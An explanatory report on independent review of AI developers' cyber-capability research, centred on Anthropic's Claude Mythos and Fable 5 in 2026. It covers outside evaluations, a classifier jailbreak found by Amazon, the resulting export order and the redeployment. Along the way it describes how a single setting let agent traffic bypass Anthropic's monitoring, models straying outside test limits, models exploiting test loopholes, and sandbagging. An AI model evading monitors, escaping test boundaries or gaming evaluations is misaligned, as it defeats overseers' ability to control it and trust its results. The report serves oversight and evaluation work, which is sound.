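# Independent Reviews of AI Developers' Cyber-Capability Research, and Who Should Choose the Reviewers

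## What outside reviewers examine and what makes them independent

AI developers that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do cyber-capability research to find out how well their models can hack computers and break codes. Their researchers set models to look for flaws in software, break into practice networks and search for weaknesses in encryption. The results affect which models go on sale, which software gets repaired first and what governments do about either, but much of the evidence stays inside the company. In an external review, people the developer does not employ examine this research. Some reviewers work for governments, chiefly at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Others work for security companies, universities or nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models and reviews developers'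 claims about risk.

### What the research consists of

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that someone can exploit to cause harm. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe one they found using a model made by Anthropic, their employer. The flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start.

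An exploit is a working attack built on a flaw. In the OpenBSD case, an attacker reports a stretch of data that starts about two billion positions away from anything the machine has sent. This makes the arithmetic overflow, so two mutually exclusive conditions both test true, and the machine writes to an invalid address and crashes. The attacker can repeat this whenever the machine restarts. Many flaws never become exploits. In FFmpeg, a video library, the same team found a 16-year-old mistake that lets a doctored file write a few bytes where it shouldn't, but thought it would be hard to build a working exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, both of which an attacker needs.

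Carlini and colleagues ran these searches in a container, a walled-off part of a computer, with no internet connection. The container held the program under study and its source code, and they essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. UK AISI builds its own targets. In its capture-the-flag tests, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden item, the flag. In its cyber ranges, a model must work its way across a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range with 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours.

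Ciphers need a different kind of search. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in ciphers and digital signatures. If a cipher swaps each letter for another, the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for E, and the other letters can soon be worked out. Modern ciphers don't have such simple weaknesses. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, and cryptanalysts call any method faster than trying them all a break. A method that needs 2^120 steps is 256 times faster but still hopeless in practice. Cryptanalysts have had less time to attack post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers.

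### Four objects of review

A particular finding is the easiest thing to give an outside reviewer. For a software flaw, the reviewer needs the exact version of the software, the steps that trigger the flaw and preferably a working demonstration. With this material, a competent outsider can confirm the flaw without using the model. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists much the same items for the reports that OpenAI sends to software makers. For an attack on a cipher, the reviewer needs the written argument and, if the full attack is too slow to run, code that breaks a reduced version of the cipher.

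Reviewers need more evidence to check claims about how the finding came about. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues did a thousand runs, for a total of just under $20,000, and could not have known beforehand which would succeed. A reviewer who saw only the successful run would underestimate the cost of the discovery by a factor of hundreds.

A model's general hacking ability is harder to measure, because the score depends on the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim they are testing, which tools and supporting software the model had, how much computing they allowed it and how they looked for spurious results. Each of these can change the score a lot. In one set of UK AISI tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model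 reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting loopholes in the test. Reviewers therefore need transcripts and a description of the target as well as scores. AISI cautions that its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results don't show how the model would do against a well-defended company.

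Hacking tests can do damage if the model reaches real systems. To judge whether the testing was safe, a reviewer needs to know where the boundary of the test lay, what the testers told the model, which passwords it could reach, who was watching and what would have made them stop. After models strayed outside the intended limits in tests by two outside organisations in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to review its own approach to most of these points. A written plan isn't enough evidence, since one of the two organisations had meant to keep its tests off the internet but misconfigured the connection.

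To investigate an accident, a reviewer needs activity logs, the version of the model involved, records from the affected machines, and access to the staff who were on duty. An embedded assessor, an outside reviewer who works inside the developer with access to internal systems or staff, is best placed to get these. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining evidence from systems, people and documents so that each can be checked against the others. It gives the example of a METR staff member who spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

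### Why readers cannot simply trust or discount the developer

Alarming results bring publicity and customers. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* quotes Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two US presidents' administrations, calling Anthropic's dramatic announcement of the model in April 2026 "a PR success, if nothing else". Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said organisations rarely suffer commercially from predicting disaster. Both still thought the model was a significant advance.

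Developers also have reasons to play results down. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) notes that rules such as the EU AI Act increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny, so a low score can spare a company that scrutiny. That paper is concerned with models that hide their ability, which is known as sandbagging. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people often think of sandbagging as something developers would do to get a better result from an outside tester. Candour can also harm a company. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) included a Financial Times count in which risk, regulation and restrictions took up 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and 0.6 from OpenAI. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring on a US ban on foreign access to its newest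 models. A word count can't establish that, but other companies may still conclude that candour is risky. Liability is another concern, since Charnock and colleagues note that incident reports and board minutes may become open to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them with a reviewer.

Because the pressures run in both directions, a reader can't correct for bias by discounting every claim. Seeing the evidence would resolve much of the doubt, but publishing it is often unsafe. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells those who can repair it before telling the public, because attackers can exploit a published flaw until users install the repair. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

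As a stopgap, Anthropic published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from documents. Nobody can feasibly produce a second document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people affected. A match will prove that Anthropic had the document in April, but it won't prove that the document was right or reveal the reports that Anthropic left out. Those omissions are the main complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but the public had no figure for false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that openness alone cannot produce well-founded trust, since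 many of the details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone from outside therefore has to be given access to those details.

A vendor, the company that makes the software, can fix a flaw reported to it. A government usually can't fix the code, but it can warn thousands of users at once or press a slow vendor to act. Its intelligence agencies may prefer to exploit the flaw while it remains unfixed, and it may also regulate the developer reporting the flaw. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, the company normally reports privately to the vendor or open-source maintainer, with no strict timetable for publication. In certain circumstances, OpenAI may report to the US cybersecurity agency CISA or to emergency response teams in other countries without the vendor's consent. Government bodies are more obvious recipients for a weakness in a cipher, which may have no single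 vendor because hundreds of products can use the same method.

### Six questions about independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their equipment. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue them over time. Taking part in an evaluation does not guarantee these conditions. In a joint government exercise in 2025, for example, Kenyan researchers built tasks and tools and translated test data, but there is no record of them running the models.

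A review's independence can be judged by asking who commissions it, who chooses the reviewer, who pays, who controls access, who may redact, and who decides on publication. Suppose an imaginary developer, Alder, has a model that found a flaw in a program banks use to check digital signatures. The flaw makes the program accept forged signatures of a certain shape as genuine. Alder wants to announce the finding but first asks an outside cryptographer to look at it.

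Alder commissions the review, so it sets the question and the date. It asks whether the forgery works, but not how many of the model's other reports were wrong. A banking regulator would have wanted to know which banks were exposed. Charnock and colleagues suspect that developers who can request a review whenever they like will do so more readily when they expect good results.

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can favour a sympathetic one. Alder, for example, could choose from three qualified cryptographers the one who spoke well of its last model. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and others want someone other than the developer to choose. Whoever chooses also vets reviewers for competence, conflicts of interest and trustworthiness with secrets. This vetting is necessary, but it can also be used to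 exclude a critic.

Payment can also affect a reviewer's independence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial incentive to favor the developer. But the hope of another contract can still influence reviewers, and a cryptographer who refuses the fee may still need Alder's model for later research.

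Alder shows the cryptographer the forgery and the code several weeks before the public sees them, but withholds the logs of the model's 400 other reports. The cryptographer can therefore confirm that this forgery works but cannot tell how often the model is wrong. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

The contract lets Alder remove material from the reviewer's report, and Alder does so twice. It cuts the forged signature, which thieves could use while banks are still updating. It also cuts a remark that a free, ten-year-old testing tool finds the same flaw in an hour. Only the first cut protects anyone. Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right to redact sensitive details, under which the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a cut affects the conclusions.

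The last question is who decides whether anything is published at all. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the sample clauses OpenAI has released treat the assessor's own work, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential. If the forgery had failed under clauses like those, Alder could have dropped the announcement and nobody would have learned that a review had taken place. A review can also be independent on some of the six questions and not on others. If the regulator had picked the cryptographer and held the right to publish, it would matter much less that Alder paid the bill.

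### Checking, judging and endorsing

OpenAI sorts its external testing into three kinds. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of a model, as several did with GPT-5 on offensive hacking and other risks. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine OpenAI's methods and results without repeating the experiments. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because few outside organisations could have retrained it to behave as dangerously as possible. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. In expert probing, specialists try out their own scenarios on the model and answer a survey. OpenAI arranges all three kinds, so knowing which kind was used doesn't answer the six questions. The kind of testing does affect what a reviewer can claim. For example, a methodology reviewer can judge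 whether a method is sound but can't confirm from that review alone that the resulting number is right.

Alder's cryptographer checked that the finding is correct by watching the banks' program accept the forgery. Its importance depends on other facts, such as how many banks switch on the affected option and what else would stop a thief, and a cryptographer may be no better placed than anyone else to judge those. An endorsement is a public statement of support for a claim, and it can be made without a review. If Alder's press release quotes the cryptographer calling the model a turning point, many readers will assume the cryptographer evaluated the whole model rather than one forgery.

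The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofit institutions chartered by Congress in 1863, keep these roles separate. In June 2026 they released *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a "rapid expert consultation" by Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises its conclusion that AI is likely to favour attackers at first and may favour defenders later. A family fund paid for the consultation. The acknowledgements list five reviewers and their employers separately from the people who advised the authors. The Academies did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and the reviewers did not see the final draft before its release. Susan J. Curry of the University of Iowa oversaw the review and had to ensure that it was independent and that the authors carefully considered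 every comment. The authors alone are responsible for the content.

The cryptographer Paul Kocher is on that list because he commented on a draft, so his name there doesn't imply that he agrees with it. The same arrangement would work well enough for Alder's announcement, but it would solve only part of the problem. The Academies could show reviewers their own draft without asking any AI company, but reviewers can't examine Alder's 400 withheld reports until Alder gives them access.

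## Claude Mythos: outside tests in April 2026 and a government order in June

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Outsiders could test the model only if the company gave them access. For two months the public had to judge it from Anthropic's own account, a British government evaluation and the remarks of companies with access. In June Anthropic released two successors. Three days later a research report prompted the US government to issue an order that took both offline. Hardly anyone outside the government and two companies had read that report.

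### What Anthropic claimed and how it checked

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and build working attacks on them. Its ability to build attacks was the bigger change. In one experiment, the team started from flaws that an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Because the flaws were already known, the experiment measured skill at exploiting flaws, not finding them.

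A second test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The team graded the worst crash a model could cause on a five-step scale, where the top step means the attacker fully controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic ran both comparisons itself. It also reported that engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. In one of its failures, the model found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' software apart but couldn't produce a working exploit.

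Anthropic checked the flaws in three ways. First, because most of them involved memory errors, it could use a standard tool that detects when a running program touches memory it shouldn't. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real. Second, Anthropic gave each report to a fresh copy of Mythos Preview to assess whether the flaw was real and interesting. Third, security contractors examined reports by hand before anything went to the software's maintainers. The contractors rated 198 reports for severity, and 98% of their ratings were within one level of the model's.

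From these figures Anthropic estimated that, if the pattern held, it had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. This estimate is less reliable than the checks themselves, because the company sent its most severe reports to the contractors first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. The contractors, whom Anthropic chose and paid, also saw only reports that had passed the model's own filter.

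*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos's skill at building attacks as a primary reason for holding the model back. According to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of the April assessment, showed some 700 security researchers in March what the new models could do. Two days later he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet". The plan that followed, Project Glasswing, gave software makers a head start so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

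Anthropic's announcement (2026) listed eleven other organisations, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Nvidia, Amazon, Apple Partner With Anthropic On AI Cybersecurity Effort* (Suresh, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million for open-source security groups. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the programme's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

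Limiting access this way made the claims harder to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who didn't doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it wasn't clear what part humans had played.

### The AISI and Epoch AI assessments

The UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation six days after the announcement. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in a note on the episode, the institute had early access to the model and had been running the same kinds of test since 2023. The institute could therefore compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish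 all 32 steps of the simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is more informative. AISI also reported that the model could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

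The evaluation only partly supports Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws, although the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read it as independent support for that claim. AISI built its networks with weaknesses in them and watched the model break in. It didn't examine the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found in real software, so readers still had to trust the company and its contractors about those.

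Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI later explained that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners on 7 April, and it attributes the Cooling Tower success to the stronger version. AISI's first evaluation, which governments and newspapers had to rely on in April, therefore seems to have described a weaker model than the one the partners were already using. This is a risk of advance access, because a reviewer who must finish near launch day has to test whatever version the developer has ready some time earlier.

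Epoch AI, a research group, published its own review on 11 June. It ran no tests but collected all the public evidence it could find. It combined about fifteen sets of tests on exploiting flaws into one index and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal, which Epoch AI attributes to tests of the early version and to older tests on which both scored close to the maximum. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. AISI ran one of them and Anthropic built another, so the index isn't wholly independent of Anthropic, but it doesn't rest on the company's word alone.

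The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a lot of money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given as much spending. The startup AISLE claimed even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

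Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Measuring this advantage properly would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

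### What a partner's praise is worth

The Glasswing partners' own statements, as Epoch AI summarises them, were more restrained than one might expect. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers but said it had not found any new kind of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, and credited this partly to OpenAI's models. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, had both seen the model combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. AWS said the model was better than earlier ones and had helped strengthen some of the company's best-tested code.

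These companies had run the model on their own software, some of which outsiders aren't allowed to read. Mozilla can judge better than almost anyone whether a flaw in Firefox is real, but it is less able to judge how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was, because the partners had suddenly received large amounts of free computing and were looking harder for flaws than before.

The commercial ties vary. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through AWS. Google and Microsoft also sell access through their clouds. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the kind of attack that the model made more plausible, so it benefits from alarm about AI hacking whichever company's model causes it. The Linux Foundation was a partner and also passed $2.5 million of Anthropic's money to an open-source security programme, according to the trade site Tech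 Jacks Solutions. Mozilla and Cloudflare had access through the programme, and Mozilla had already benefited from the older model's discovery of 112 flaws.

There are two reasons to discount what partners say. A partner that wants to keep its access has reason to be polite. Also, only some of the roughly 50 initial partners described their results in public, and a company that found little has less reason to do so. But nobody could test the model without accepting Anthropic's terms, and AISI needed the company's permission as much as Mozilla did. AISI's evidence is stronger because it brought its own tests, ran them on rival models and reported where Mythos Preview failed. A partner could have done the same with its own code by stating how much it spent, how many reports were wrong and what an older model found for the same money.

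A developer's partners sometimes produce unfavorable findings about it, as Amazon did. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a seller of its models and a founding member of Glasswing, but two months after the launch its researchers produced the evidence that led the government to act against Anthropic.

### The finding, the order and the dispute

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on more than half a dozen people involved. Earlier in the year the company had fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of its models. In the spring it gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, The Washington Post reported. One was a South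 Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before the next release.

That release came on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations tested these safeguards before launch, and together with Anthropic's own teams they spent thousands of hours doing so. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range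 of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks.

Amazon's researchers soon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work on flawed code that its safeguards were meant to block. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

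This account rests on unnamed sources, but several outlets reported it independently. One source told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week (Sultan, Nellis and Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). The Information ran the headline *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon would only say that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Anthropic has since confirmed on the record that the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers.

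The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, the order also locked out UK AISI, one of the few outside bodies that had tested the safeguards.

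Anthropic complied but disputed the basis of the order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other companies' models, including GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the results of fuller tests. Several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement did not include this detail and referred only to identifying "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

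Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a great deal at stake. Amazon may have seen matters similarly. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports secondhand that Amazon's own tests found the same behaviour in every leading model it tried, including its own. If that is right, Amazon and Anthropic agreed on the main technical fact, and the argument was about how the government should respond.

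The administration had other reasons too. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the order came partly from a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said in *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) that the company had at first refused to do anything about the finding, but a source close to Anthropic denied this. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5, but a source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that the government did not object.

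### A test at the NSA, known at second hand

On 11 June, the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Rudd has not confirmed it publicly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, whose report KIRO 7 carried.

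About ten days later the remark spread widely online as a story that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA. The Economist writer who had quoted it then issued a correction. According to Tom's Hardware, the break-in took place during an authorised internal exercise in which the testers combined Mythos with other tools. Capacity reported that an unnamed official had given the Associated Press a milder version, in which the model identified certain flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time.

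The senator's and the official's accounts can't both be complete, because breaking into a system is much more than finding a flaw in it. To decide between them, a reader would need to know which systems the testers chose, whether the model started inside the network, what the other tools contributed and how much the operators helped. None of that is public, and much of it probably never will be. There is good reason to believe that a test took place and that it impressed people with access to the results, but very little basis for estimating the model's ability. There is also no public evidence that the test led to the order, although officials who knew about the test would have had a reason to take Amazon's report seriously, and they couldn't have shared that reason with Anthropic's defenders.

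### Who vouched for Anthropic

Before the order, Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. The model did what defenders need it to do, and the researchers then carried out several manual steps. She thought nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software.

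Moussouris was well qualified. She had created bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, for Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (reproduced in Willison, 2026), and she could evidently publish her opinion. But Anthropic had chosen and commissioned her, and she describes reading the paper but doesn't mention trying to repeat its tests. She also had a settled position on the policy, having spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work.

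Officials rejected her on other grounds. Axios reported that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". It didn't help that her admirers included Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had fired as head of the government's cybersecurity agency during his first term. Her politics have no bearing on whether her reading of the paper was right, but Anthropic needed to persuade the administration and had picked a reviewer whom officials would not listen to.

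Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that over 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday 14 June, including some from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* reported that the number soon passed 50, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put it at nearly 150 two days after the first count. The signatories argued that other models, including Chinese ones, had the same ability, so the order deprived defenders of a good tool and did little to stop attackers.

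According to Moussouris, the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's paper. Many of them used AI models for security work every day, so their statement that rival models could find flaws in code is credible. But they had no basis for the letter's claim that there was no real risk behind the order. Stamos himself was more careful when he told Axios that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, but only the restricted Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automatic attacks. The letter shows that people with relevant expertise endorsed Anthropic's position, but it has little value as a review of the disputed evidence.

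Anthropic also sent its own experts, including Carlini, to Washington to argue that the world was better off with Fable 5 than without it. Carlini had argued against releasing Mythos in March, but his two positions are compatible, since Fable 5 had safeguards and the March version did not. He was a good choice partly because he was known as a skeptic. In 2019, while at Google, he had thought OpenAI unreasonable for suggesting that its model GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release, and the head of the security company Trail of Bits, which helped Anthropic process its bugs, called him the field's "professional skeptic". But he was also an employee defending his employer's product. The team began its meetings at the weekend and met at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan.

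### How the models came back, and what an agreed review could have changed

Over the following two weeks Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the report and the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own account would be stronger evidence. IBTimes UK noted that the government had recently told the body that vets such models to stop publishing its reports. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to the public. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that his department had worked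 with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

CAISI could have played the same part on 12 June. It belongs to the department that sent the letter, and it has the staff to repeat this kind of experiment. The central technical question was simply whether other models on the market could do the same thing with the same code. A reviewer with the Amazon paper, the original transcripts and access to half a dozen models could probably have answered it within a few days. Instead, Anthropic answered it alone, and the models were off the market for nearly three weeks.

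For such a review to settle anything, the two sides would have had to agree in advance on more than who the reviewer would be. They would have needed a rule about who receives the evidence, since Anthropic says it had to guess which report the government meant. They would also have needed a deadline longer than 90 minutes and an interim measure, such as blocking the reported technique while the reviewer worked. Most importantly, they would have needed a common standard, which they lacked. Anthropic measured the finding by how much it added to what attackers could already do with other models. One administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters because of the model behind them, even if nothing dangerous has come through yet.

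Anthropic has since proposed a standard for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The four criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparisons are right, but it might well score high on ease of discovery, since the requests were ordinary. The proposal of 30 June gives no formula for combining the four scores, and the companies drafting it are largely the ones whose products it would grade. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff to work beside its testers. This arrangement builds on an executive order of 2 June. None of these commitments provides for a reviewer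 whom both sides would accept when they disagree.

An agreed review would not have addressed the suspicions about China, the dispute over the access list or whatever officials had learned from the NSA's test. Even if the review had found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the government might have issued the same order. But it would have had to defend the order on one of those other grounds, and Anthropic would have known that a better classifier would not be enough.

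## The HAWK and AES attacks: how outsiders checked published code-breaking results

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic released two code-breaking results with full papers and program code that anyone could examine, unlike the Amazon report behind the June order. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate method for digital signatures, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack endangers any system in use. Outsiders could check the HAWK result far more fully, because a single server can carry out that attack on a small key in an afternoon, while no computer could carry out the AES attack.

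### How the HAWK attack works

A digital signature shows who sent a message. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to submit more post-quantum signature methods. HAWK was submitted by an international team that includes Léo Ducas of Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI. It signs quickly, and its signatures are only 555 bytes long. In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of the competition.

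HAWK disguises a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. It starts with the grid of points whose coordinates are all whole numbers and describes it with a different set of basic steps. The secret key, B, is a two-by-two table of polynomials that converts one description into the other. The public key is the product B\*B, where B\* is B flipped across its diagonal with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. The public key gives the lengths of the new steps and the angles between them but doesn't reveal B. Anyone who works out B, or an equivalent table, can forge signatures.

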